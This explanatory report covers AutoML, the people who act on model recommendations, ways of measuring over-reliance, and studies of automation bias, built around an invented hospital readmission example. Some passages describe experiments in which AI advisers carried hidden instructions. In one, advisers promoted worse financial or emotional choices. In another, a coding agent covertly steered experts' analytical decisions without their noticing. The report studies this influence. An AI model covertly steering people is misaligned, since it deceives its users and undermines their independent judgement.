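# Acting on AutoML recommendations: over-reliance, user feedback loops and models that adapt to their users

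## What an AutoML recommendation is and who acts on it

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that builds predictive models with little human work. Usually, a person supplies a table of past cases and names the column to predict. The software prepares the data, tries different types of model with different settings, and returns the one that predicts best on cases it held back for testing. Some products also deploy the model and update it later.

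The people who act on a model's results usually did not help build it. A loan officer sees a credit score, a nurse sees a flag beside a patient's name, and a viewer sees a row of suggested videos. These are all recommendations, meaning predictions, scores or suggested actions that a person sees and can override. The person's response determines what happens to the borrower or the patient. It also becomes part of the data that the next version of the model may learn from, so people and the model can influence each other over many rounds.

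### The five stages of a project

*The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems* (Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys, 2022) divides a machine-learning project into five stages: problem, data, model, deployment and maintenance. For example, a hospital might want fewer patients to come back soon after discharge. At the problem stage, somebody decides to predict readmission and to give high-risk patients a place on a support programme. At the data stage, staff collect past admissions, join records from several systems, correct errors and derive useful columns, such as the number of visits in the past year. The model stage consists of fitting and comparing candidate models. Deployment connects the chosen model to the ward's computers, so that a result appears when a patient is about to leave. Maintenance means checking whether the results still match what happens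 to patients, and retraining the model on newer data when they no longer do.

AutoML began at the model stage. The software fits one configuration, such as a collection of decision trees of a certain depth, on part of the data and scores its predictions on another part. It uses the scores so far to pick the next configuration, and repeats until time runs out. The best-scoring configuration, or a weighted blend of several good ones, becomes the model. The choice of model therefore depends heavily on what the score measures. Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024) complain in *Position* that AutoML tools mainly optimise predictive performance. Many applications also need a model that people can interpret or that treats groups fairly, and these aims are hard to express in advance as a single number.

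### How much of this software does in 2026

Language-model agents can now carry out the model stage on request. Such an agent can read files and write, run and correct code, so a user can describe the model they want in ordinary words, without needing a data scientist. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave a single agent session 24 hours on each of 30 competitions from Kaggle, a site where data scientists compete to build the best model for a set problem. Running on the language model GLM 5.2, the agent earned medals in 62.5% of the competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of the more elaborate systems they tested with the same language model, hardware and time. A day's run cost less than $100, with about $12 in language-model charges and between $24 and $85 in hardware.

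A Kaggle competition, however, comes with its problem stated, its data collected and its score defined, and nobody has to use the model afterwards. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026), a study of agents that build models for monitoring the condition of machinery, faults the benchmarks for scoring predictions on fixed competition data without testing whether a delivered model keeps working on unseen machines. *Trustworthy Self-Composable Big-Data-as-a-Service* (2026) adds that most evaluations neglect monitoring and rollback (returning to an earlier version when a new one fails).

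The agents show the same imbalance. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) sorted 45 systems by the stages they cover. Most could explore data and draw charts, while deployment and monitoring had the least coverage. Over 90% of the systems lacked explicit trust and safety mechanisms. None demonstrated retraining on new data or automatic detection of distribution shift, a change between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives.

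Two very large platforms have since gone further. At the short-video company Kuaishou, the system in *AgentX* (2026) proposes changes to the video recommender, writes the code, releases it to part of the audience and runs an A/B test, which compares people who get the new version with people who get the old one. In three weeks it turned 374 ideas into 10 changes fit for launch. Human reviewers remain in the process, and protective measures can block a change even if it does well on its main target. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, 2026) describes agents at YouTube that screen ideas quickly on stand-in measures and then test the best ones on live traffic. Several of their changes have gone into production. Both companies choose between versions by how viewers behave. Kuaishou's reported gains include a 0.561% increase in time spent in the app.

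Outside such firms, people still do most of the work at the start and end of a project. Khuat and colleagues expected problem formulation to be the last stage to need humans, and that has held up so far. Even the Kuaishou agents start from a business aim that somebody gives them. An ordinary hospital in 2026 can get a good model in a day, but it has much less help deciding what to predict or noticing a year later that the model is out of date.

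### The hospital in numbers

The invented hospital discharges 1,000 patients a month, of whom 200 would return without extra help. Its AutoML-built model gives every patient a risk score, and the hospital has set the cut-off so that the model flags 250 of them for the support programme. The flag is correct for 150 of those 250.

| | Would return without help | Would not return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
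| Flagged | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 700 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The model is right about 150 + 700 = 850 patients, an accuracy of 85%. This makes it look better than it is, since a model that never flagged anybody would be right about 800. Precision and recall describe it better. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 150 out of 250, or 60%. Its recall, the share of returning patients it catches, is 150 out of 200, or 75%.

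The programme halves a patient's risk of readmission. If every flagged patient gets a place and nobody else does, 75 of the 150 who would have been readmitted stay out of hospital, and monthly readmissions fall from 200 to 125. Another 100 places go to patients who would have stayed out of hospital without the programme.

A discharge nurse decides who gets a place. The nurse sees only whether the patient is flagged, and cannot know which cell of the table the patient belongs in. Reliance means following the recommendation, whatever the nurse says about trusting the model. It becomes over-reliance when the recommendation is wrong, as when the nurse enrols one of the 100 or sends home one of the 50 without support. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct recommendation, for instance by refusing a place to one of the 150. An override is any decision that departs from the recommendation. A nurse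 who knows which patients live alone, and who uses overrides to move 20 places from people who do not need them to 20 patients the model missed, prevents ten more readmissions a month.

### Builders, operators and end users

The hospital case has three roles. The builder is the analyst who used the AutoML product or instructed an agent. The operator is the hospital, which runs the model, sets the cut-off and decides when to make changes. The end user is the nurse, who acts on the output. Patients have none of these roles but bear the consequences. In a small firm, one person may be both builder and operator, and at Kuaishou, software does part of the building.

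Khuat and colleagues similarly distinguish "productive" involvement in machine learning, which creates a model, from "consumptive" involvement, which uses it. They also explain why the builder's figures can't show whether a model is good enough for its users. Listeners may tolerate disliking 40% of the songs a service recommends, but a system that recommended criminal convictions with a 20% false-positive rate would be appalling.

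In AutoML research, "user" almost always means a builder. Lindauer and colleagues list domain experts, data scientists and machine-learning researchers as the groups that AutoML serves, and treat the people affected by the models as mostly out of scope. Of the three groups, domain experts are closest to the nurse, but they set the software's aim and want to understand the resulting model. Nobody asked the nurse what the aim should be, and the nurse is busy clearing a ward.

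### What studies of AutoML users have found

The user studies therefore deal with the decision to release a model and the work around it. In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) tested trust by asking whether people would deploy a model. They gave 20 students with machine-learning experience two packets of screenshots from a commercial AutoML product that had built models for approving loans. One packet showed the product's ordinary interface. The other added either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the software had created new columns. After seeing the ordinary packet, 17 of the 20 students would not deploy any of the models. After the fuller one, 16 would deploy at least one, and average trust rose from 3.2 to 4.1 on a five-point scale.

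The researchers added a page of explanation but did not change the models, so willingness to deploy rose while predictive quality stayed the same. The experiment could not show whether the extra trust was deserved. The same students also ranked 27 kinds of information by their importance for trust, and put performance measures at the top. The hospital's 85% shows how far one such measure can mislead, and builders cannot always choose which measures they see. One data scientist interviewed for *AutoML in The Wild* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023) recalled a platform that reported only precision. In the hospital, precision alone would not reflect the 50 patients the model misses.

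*Fits and Starts* (Crisan and Fiore-Gartland, 2021) reports interviews with 17 analysts and 12 managers, of whom eight actively used AutoML, ten were experimenting with it and eleven knew of it but didn't use it. The interviewees saw three uses for it: automating routine work, making quick prototypes, and letting people without training build models. The last use alarmed many of them. "People will make horrific mistakes and not realize they've made them," one said, and another would have restricted the tools to data scientists. They found building models fast and easy compared with the work around it. One team spent 40 to 50% of its time bringing data together, and monitoring deployed models still took considerable human effort. The interviews predate capable agents, so their account of coding work is dated, but their account of governance seems less so, since later agents do little after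 deployment.

Sun and colleagues spoke to 19 people who had used AutoML at work, mostly engineers, researchers and data scientists. They complained about customisation, privacy and transparency, and two of them described AutoML as a "double black-box", an opaque process that produces an opaque model. To cope, they devised their own checks. A software engineer in finance compared new credit scores with those from the firm's previous model and grew suspicious when the two differed widely. This check is sensible, but it measures agreement with the old model, and a better model would also disagree with the old one.

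Newer interfaces make building models easier still. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management* (Yao, Zhang and Huang, 2025), 15 people built an image classifier and a text classifier twice, once by chatting with a language-model system and once by writing code for AutoGluon, an established AutoML library. With the chat system, 14 of the 15 finished the image task and all 15 finished the text task, against 11 and 10 with AutoGluon, and they took about half the time. It is believable that the chat system was easier to use, but the details are less convincing. Nearly three quarters of the participants already knew Python. The chat system's text model had already been trained on the same public collection of sentences that supplied the test, which weakens the comparison of accuracy. The paper also reports in one place that the chat system eliminated syntax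 errors and in another that users met 2.1 per session.

These four studies had 87 participants in total, nearly all of whom build models, manage people who do, or are learning how. None followed someone who had to act, case after case, on a model that another person had built. End users appear only in passing. One of Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's interviewees described giving finished results to business teams who didn't act on them, partly because they didn't believe in prediction models. That would be under-reliance if the predictions were right, but the account comes from the disappointed builder. A researcher in the study by Sun and colleagues had used a commercial AutoML service in a voice-based self-tracking app. The service kept turning "7 to 9" into "729", so the end users testing the app changed their speech to suit the model, saying "7 to 9 in the morning" at the researcher's request.

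Evidence about people in the nurse's position therefore has to come mainly from other predictive models in use and from AI assistants. Much of it should carry over, because a flag looks the same on the screen whether a statistician or an AutoML product built the model, and the temptation to accept a wrong one is presumably the same too. Two differences could still matter. The builder of an AutoML model may understand it less well, and so be less able to tell the nurse why a patient wasn't flagged. The operator may also replace the model more often, because a new one takes so little work to build.

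### The cycle from prediction to updated model

A deployed model goes through the same six steps again and again. In the hospital they run as follows.

1. Predict. On the day of discharge the model computes a risk score from the patient's record.
2. Show. The ward's software turns the score into a flag, or into nothing, on the nurse's screen.
3. Decide. The nurse enrols the patient or does not.
4. Record. The hospital stores the recommendation, the nurse's decision and, some weeks later, whether the patient came back. It may also store a reason, if the nurse gave one.
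5. Retrain. The builder, or software on a timer, fits the model again with the new records included.
6. Release. The operator replaces the old model with the new one, and the nurse's next patient gets a score from the replacement.

The cycle is a feedback loop because the model's outputs change the data its successor learns from. A flagged patient who joins the programme and stays well is recorded as someone who did not return, even though the flag may have been correct.

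People make choices at nearly every step, often without noticing. Someone chose to show the nurse a flag instead of a percentage. Someone also decided whether to record the nurse's decision or only the patient's outcome, and a hospital that records only outcomes cannot tell a bad recommendation from a good one that the nurse ignored. People also choose the pace of changes. The hospital might retrain once a year, while Kuaishou got ten launchable changes in three weeks, even though *AgentX* describes the viewers' response as a delayed signal and the target as shifting with the company's objectives.

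At the release step, the cycle returns to the nurse, with whom it started. The nurse has spent months learning when the old model tends to be wrong. The updated model may flag a familiar type of patient that the old one never flagged, and nothing on the screen shows that the model has changed unless the operator has said so.

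## Measuring whether people follow the right recommendations

Once flags appear on its nurses' screens, the hospital will want to know whether the nurses use them well. It could ask the nurses how much they trust the model, or count how often their decisions match its recommendations. Both methods are easy and common, but neither can distinguish a nurse who follows only the good recommendations from one who follows them all.

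### Trust scores and agreement rates

People may follow a model they distrust, as when a nurse goes along with it because the ward is full. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's answers to a questionnaire about relying on an AI system and how often they took its advice, so the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The measure of behaviour included all the advice people followed, whether or not it was right.

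Ratings of helpfulness can mislead more seriously. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to rate options in financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), two of the three advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and one of them also used established techniques of influence. Both made the odds of preferring the worse option roughly five to eight times higher. In the financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants still called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. Comparing preferences before and after the advice showed an influence that most participants' ratings did not reflect.

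The agreement fraction, which is the share of all decisions that match the model's, at least measures behaviour. To see what it misses, suppose a nurse judges 1,000 past patients without seeing the model's flags. The model was not trained on these patients' records, and the records predate the support programme, so each outcome shows what happened without extra help. A decision is right if it gives a place in the programme to somebody who later returned, or no place to somebody who didn't. The nurse and the model are both right about 650 patients and both wrong about 50. Only the nurse is right about 100, and only the model is right about 200.

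With two possible answers, the nurse and the model also agree whenever both are wrong. The nurse therefore agrees with the model on 700 patients, or 70%, before seeing any flags. After seeing them, the nurse changes 210 of the 300 decisions on which they disagreed. Agreement rises to 91%, and the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the person moves to the model's answer, is 70%. Both figures are the same whichever 210 decisions the nurse changes, but the number of correct decisions is not. If the changes include all 200 cases where the model was right, the nurse ends up right about 940 patients. If they include all 100 cases where the nurse was originally right, the total is only 760.

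### Deciding before and after the advice

To tell these two nurses apart, researchers record two answers per case, one before the person sees the recommendation and one after, and compare both with the truth. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice at the right moments, and 20 of them used this procedure. The procedure also works with professionals. In *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), 372 Danish primary care physicians made decisions about written cases of urinary tract infection before and after receiving a diagnostic signal. The signal was randomly presented as either an AI prediction or an ordinary dipstick result of the same accuracy.

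Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for measuring this in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines them. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the model was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the model was wrong.

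Suppose the nurse switches to the model's answer in 150 of the 200 cases where only the model was right, and keeps the first answer in 40 of the 100 where only the nurse was right. When the nurse and the model agree, the nurse also keeps the first answer.

| Before the advice | Patients | What the nurse then does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 650 | Keeps the answer | 650 |
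| Only the model right | 200 | Switches in 150 | 150 |
| Only the nurse right | 100 | Holds firm in 40 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 50 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 840 |

RAIR is 75% (150 of 200) and RSR is 40% (40 of 100). With the model's help, the nurse is right about 840 patients, compared with 750 alone. But the model alone is right about 850, so the hospital would have made ten fewer mistakes by enrolling exactly the patients the model flagged. A nurse who always distinguished good advice from bad would be right about 950 patients, missing only the 50 that both the nurse and the model got wrong.

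The nurse has some ability to tell them apart. Random switching gives two ratios that add up to 100% on average, and this nurse's add up to 115%. Somebody who switched at random in 70% of disagreements would on average have a RAIR of 70% and an RSR of 30%, and be right about 820 patients. However, a colleague who always switched, with a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, would be right about 850. When the model is more accurate overall, a person with some ability to spot its mistakes can still do worse than one who always follows it. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that Schemmer and colleagues called reliance appropriate only if the person and the model together outperform either alone. With a RAIR of 75%, the nurse would have to hold firm in at least 51 of the 100 cases to meet that standard.

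Reporting only RAIR or only RSR can make a change look better or worse than it is. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based on features of the case, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. RAIR alone would have made the examples look like a clear improvement. The uncertainty ranges were wide, from 0.3% to 32.9% for the rise in RAIR and from 1% to 24.6% for the fall in RSR.

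A combined score can hide the same problem, because it rises when people simply follow advice more often, as long as most of the advice is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people recognise bad advice.

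### One nurse, several rates of over-reliance

Published figures for over-reliance are hard to compare because researchers use different denominators. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that counted following any wrong recommendation as over-reliance, whatever the person thought beforehand, which they call the traditional view. Another ten used Schemmer's ratios. The remaining two used a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues that classifies all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed.

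| Measure | Calculation | The nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions matching the model ÷ all decisions | 910 / 1,000 = 91% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the model's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 210 / 300 = 70% |
| Accuracy | Right final decisions ÷ all decisions | 840 / 1,000 = 84% |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Right final decisions after a disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 190 / 300 = 63% |
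| Over-reliance, traditional view | Wrong recommendations followed ÷ wrong recommendations | 110 / 150 = 73% |
| Under-reliance, traditional view | Right recommendations rejected ÷ right recommendations | 50 / 850 = 6% |
| RAIR | Right switches ÷ cases where only the model was right | 150 / 200 = 75% |
| RSR | Right refusals ÷ cases where only the person was right | 40 / 100 = 40% |

On the traditional view, the nurse followed 110 of the model's 150 wrong recommendations. In 50 of those cases, the nurse had already made the same mistake. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) leaves such cases out because agreement from the start does not clearly show reliance on the system. Without them, 100 wrong recommendations remain, and the nurse gave up a correct answer in 60 of those cases. Under-reliance is 6% when measured over all right recommendations, but 25% over those that would have corrected a mistake.

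None of these measures distinguishes a serious error from a minor one. In the hospital, refusing a place to a patient who would return results in half a readmission on average, while enrolling one who would not return wastes a place. An operator that cares more about preventing readmissions than saving places should calculate the ratios separately for flagged and unflagged patients.

The experiments behind the published figures also differ from work on a hospital ward. Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or paid online workers as participants, and that seven simulated the AI. Most of the studies measured reliance one decision at a time and did not track how it changed, whereas a discharge nurse sees the same model for months and remembers the patients it got wrong.

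### What a live system can measure

On a real ward, the nurse usually sees the flag before forming a view. Without an unaided first decision, the hospital cannot calculate RAIR or RSR, but it can still count overrides and compare them with outcomes (a later section examines override records).

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) gives two signs of excessive reliance that can be measured without knowing a person's first decision. One is that people accept recommendations more often than the system is right. The other is that they accept wrong recommendations more often than right ones. The invented nurse shows the first sign, accepting 91% of recommendations from a model that is right 85% of the time. But the nurse accepts 94% of the right recommendations (800 of 850) and 73% of the wrong ones, so the second sign is absent.

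Comparing by correctness is more informative. Accepting every recommendation always gives an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy, yet this nurse would make ten fewer mistakes by doing so. The acceptance rate is useful mainly as an early warning, because it can be checked against an estimate of the model's accuracy without knowing individual patients' outcomes.

Outcomes are also hard to interpret, because the programme changes them. When a nurse rejects a flag and the patient goes without a place, the rejection was right if the patient stays well and under-reliance if the patient returns. If an unflagged patient goes home without a place and returns, both the nurse and the model missed that patient. But when a flagged patient takes a place and stays well, the outcome does not show whether the flag was right. The hospital can therefore judge the flags its nurses reject much better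 than the ones they accept.

Sampling could get around the missing first decision. On one discharge in twenty, chosen at random, the nurse could record a decision before the screen shows whether there is a flag. This takes a little time, and committing first may make the nurse less inclined to follow the flag, so the sampled cases may not represent the rest. Replaying old records, as in the worked example, avoids the problem with outcomes, but the nurses aren't under the pressure of a real ward. A third option is to hide the flags on randomly chosen days and compare readmissions. That would show whether the advice helps overall, but not whether nurses follow it at the right moments, and it would withhold possibly useful warnings about real patients.

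### Decisions with no single right answer

Every measure of whether people rely on the right recommendations depends on eventually knowing which answer was right. Many decisions around a model have no right answer. The hospital has to decide whether a "soon" readmission means within 30 days or 90, and whether places in the programme should go to the patients at highest risk or to those it helps most. Competent people could disagree on both, but an agent that builds models will readily suggest an answer.

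The choice of analysis can determine the result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents received the same data and question but opposing prior beliefs, in subjects from political science to biology. They tried different analyses, tended to choose a final one that fitted their assigned beliefs, and often reached opposite conclusions. A person who accepts an agent's choice of analysis may therefore be accepting its conclusion too.

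*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial published by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin in October 2026, measured how far experts follow the right recommendations. It recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of working out what causes what. Tamkin and Joren work at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, and Herdagdelen was in its fellows programme. The participants used Claude Code to estimate whether an advisory service had made the farms in a fictional cooperative more productive. They then recommended expanding the service or ending it.

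Four analytical decisions came up along the way, each with two defensible options. As Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them, participants chose:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare farms by adjusting for their differences in level or by comparing their changes over time;
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the service;
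- whether to weight farms by production or count each one equally.

For each participant, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour on each of these decisions and on the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to switch options if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about this assigned lean. If the agent had no effect, they would match its lean about half the time, so the study could measure influence without a correct answer or an unaided first decision.

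Participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time on the four analytical decisions, so an option was 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured its rival. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that on 77% of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. When participants already had a view and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

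The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could have been due to chance. The earlier decisions seem to have mattered more. The four analytical leans alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%.

Participants' own accounts would have revealed little of this. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. An argument can be good even if an agent made it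 first, and participants may have been honestly persuaded, but the trial cannot distinguish this from simply going along with the agent.

Working with the agent was still worthwhile. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. How much people delegate may matter, though. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 professionals who took the same data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often slowed down to check.

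The trial was limited to a single task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The participants were also analysts, whom this report calls builders, and a nurse who sees a flag with no argument attached might respond differently.

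The most important limit is that the agent was instructed to favour one side, which ordinary agents are not. But KIberblick reports that an agent without such instructions still chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten hospitals each asked it to evaluate their support programmes, the evaluations might all rest on the same debatable choices, and the hospitals might mistake the matching results for independent confirmation.

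## Why people accept wrong recommendations, and what reduces it

Every option in the trial with the coding agent was defensible, but other experiments use advice that is wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer. Some participants could also see a language model's answers, and the researchers had chosen details that the model almost always got wrong.

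People rarely said "I don't know" when the model was available. In the first of five experiments, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the time, and people with it 6% of the time. The gap was about as wide when the advice appeared automatically (35% against 1%). When no money was at stake, people with the model got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as some "I don't know" responses. People with the model were also more confident. In the experiment that measured confidence, they averaged 75.9 out of 100 when no money was at stake, compared with 29.6 for people without the model.

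Physicians are also vulnerable to wrong recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without access to ChatGPT, so the difference combines the harm from bad advice on three cases with the loss of the good advice that the other group had.

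### When software chooses the features

Experiments on over-reliance rarely vary anything specific to AutoML. But *Human-crafted Features in Machine Learning Increase Trust but Risk Over-reliance* (Tang and Bosch, 2025) compared models using features (the columns a model predicts from) made by human experts with models using features made by two AutoML tools, Featuretools and TSFRESH. All the models predicted whether students would pass a course. One expert-made feature was the number of test scores above the class average, one from Featuretools was the largest running count of assignments submitted, and one from TSFRESH was the correlation of a trend line drawn through average mouse clicks.

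The participants, 179 American college students, read the features in plain English and made a prediction. They then saw the model's prediction and decided again, with more explanation of the model in later rounds. All the models were right 70 to 75% of the time. The AutoML features caused less over-reliance than the expert features. The researchers had expected the opposite, because people might credit software with more objectivity than experts.

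| Average number of decisions | Expert-made | Featuretools | TSFRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right or rejected wrong recommendation | 8.71 | 7.89 | 6.77 |
| Accepted wrong recommendation | 2.41 | 2.34 | 1.81 |
| Rejected right recommendation | 0.88 | 1.76 | 3.42 |

Students accepted nearly as many wrong recommendations with Featuretools as with expert-made features, so the paper's title somewhat overstates the danger of human-made features. Only TSFRESH clearly reduced over-reliance, but it also nearly quadrupled under-reliance.

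According to the paper, these averages are out of 36 decisions, nine of which had wrong recommendations. But each column adds up to 12, so the averages probably cover 12 decisions, three of them with wrong recommendations if the errors were evenly spread. On that reading, students using TSFRESH features accepted about 60% of wrong recommendations and 62% of right ones. The strange features made them more sceptical of all recommendations without helping them spot the wrong ones. With expert-made features, the figures were about 80% and 90%, so students were slightly better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones but still missed most errors.

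### Why people go along with bad advice

A nurse can accept a flag with one click, while checking it may mean reading the whole record and phoning the patient's family. People defer more as advice gets harder to verify, according to research reviewed in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Time pressure should make this worse, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the physicians in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes per case. Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments in which Shaw and Nave secretly varied an AI's accuracy. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither time pressure nor incentives eliminated this pattern.

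The order in which people see information also matters. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested whether an anchor, a value that pulls later estimates towards it, has a stronger effect when people see it first. Participants' estimates were on average 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when they saw the anchor before the background information, and 68% of the way when they saw it afterwards. The experiment did not involve AI advice, but a flag that is already on the screen when the nurse opens a record is also seen before the other information.

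A run of correct advice may make people less careful about checking what follows. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. Every radiologist saw the same opening run, so the study cannot show how much of the drop that run caused.

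The gap between novices and experts fits the idea that people with little confidence in their own skill defer more. A 2025 radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, also fits this idea. Wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points across all participants and by 9.6 points among students. But experts also know more, so these comparisons cannot separate the effect of knowledge from that of confidence. In the film experiments, the advice itself also raised people's confidence, so somebody who felt unsure before seeing the answer, and might have checked it, may no longer see the need.

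Another cause is "customisation bias", which matters for models that adapt to their users. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), an interview study with ophthalmologists, cites an experiment by Solomon in which people who believed they had customised a recommender were more likely to follow its recommendations, regardless of their accuracy. A hospital that tells its nurses "the model has learned from your feedback" could therefore increase over-reliance even if the update changed nothing.

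### Explanations

An explanation is meant to let people check the model's reasoning without redoing the work, so it helps only if checking it is easier than solving the problem. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. Many explanations of AutoML models would not meet it. For example, a nurse who sees a list of the features that raised a patient's score still has to work out what the model missed.

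Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on clinicians, using written hospital cases. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased recommendations made diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that neither explanations nor stated confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

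*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team's later analysis, is more favourable to explanations. It pools 1,955 results from 420 papers and reports that AI help improved people's performance more when it came with an explanation. However, this comparison is exploratory and concerns overall performance, which can rise even while people accept more wrong advice. The new analysis also covers only generative AI, not simple predictive models, so the older one is closer to the case of the nurse's flag.

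The format of an explanation can do harm. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others received a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group working alone, while the list did not significantly improve accuracy. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the justification was also wrong, possibly because a list of five makes it look as if somebody has already considered the alternatives.

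The researchers' figures only partly support their claim that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. Radiologists adopted 30% of the wrong diagnoses presented with such reasoning, and 25% to 31% of those presented with little or none. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the bare diagnosis and 65% for the top diagnosis on the list). On cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

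### Stated confidence

People can use a confidence figure to decide which recommendations to check more closely. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people received advice from one of five simulated AIs. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time and differed only in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People's accuracy after advice rose from 67% to 78% as that confidence became more informative. The fifth AI was right only 55% of the time, yet its users also reached 78%. They had scored 57% on their own, so they must have been able to tell when to ignore its advice. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, but the result suggests that a less accurate model with informative confidence can be more useful than a more accurate one without it.

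Many AutoML-built models already compute such a figure. The invented hospital discards it when it turns the risk score into a flag, so the nurse sees the same flag for a patient just above the cut-off as for one far above it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians saw ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases, three with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the benchmark accuracy and the case ratings together, so it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light is in effect a second opinion, which requires three more model runs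 per case and fails when all the models make the same mistake.

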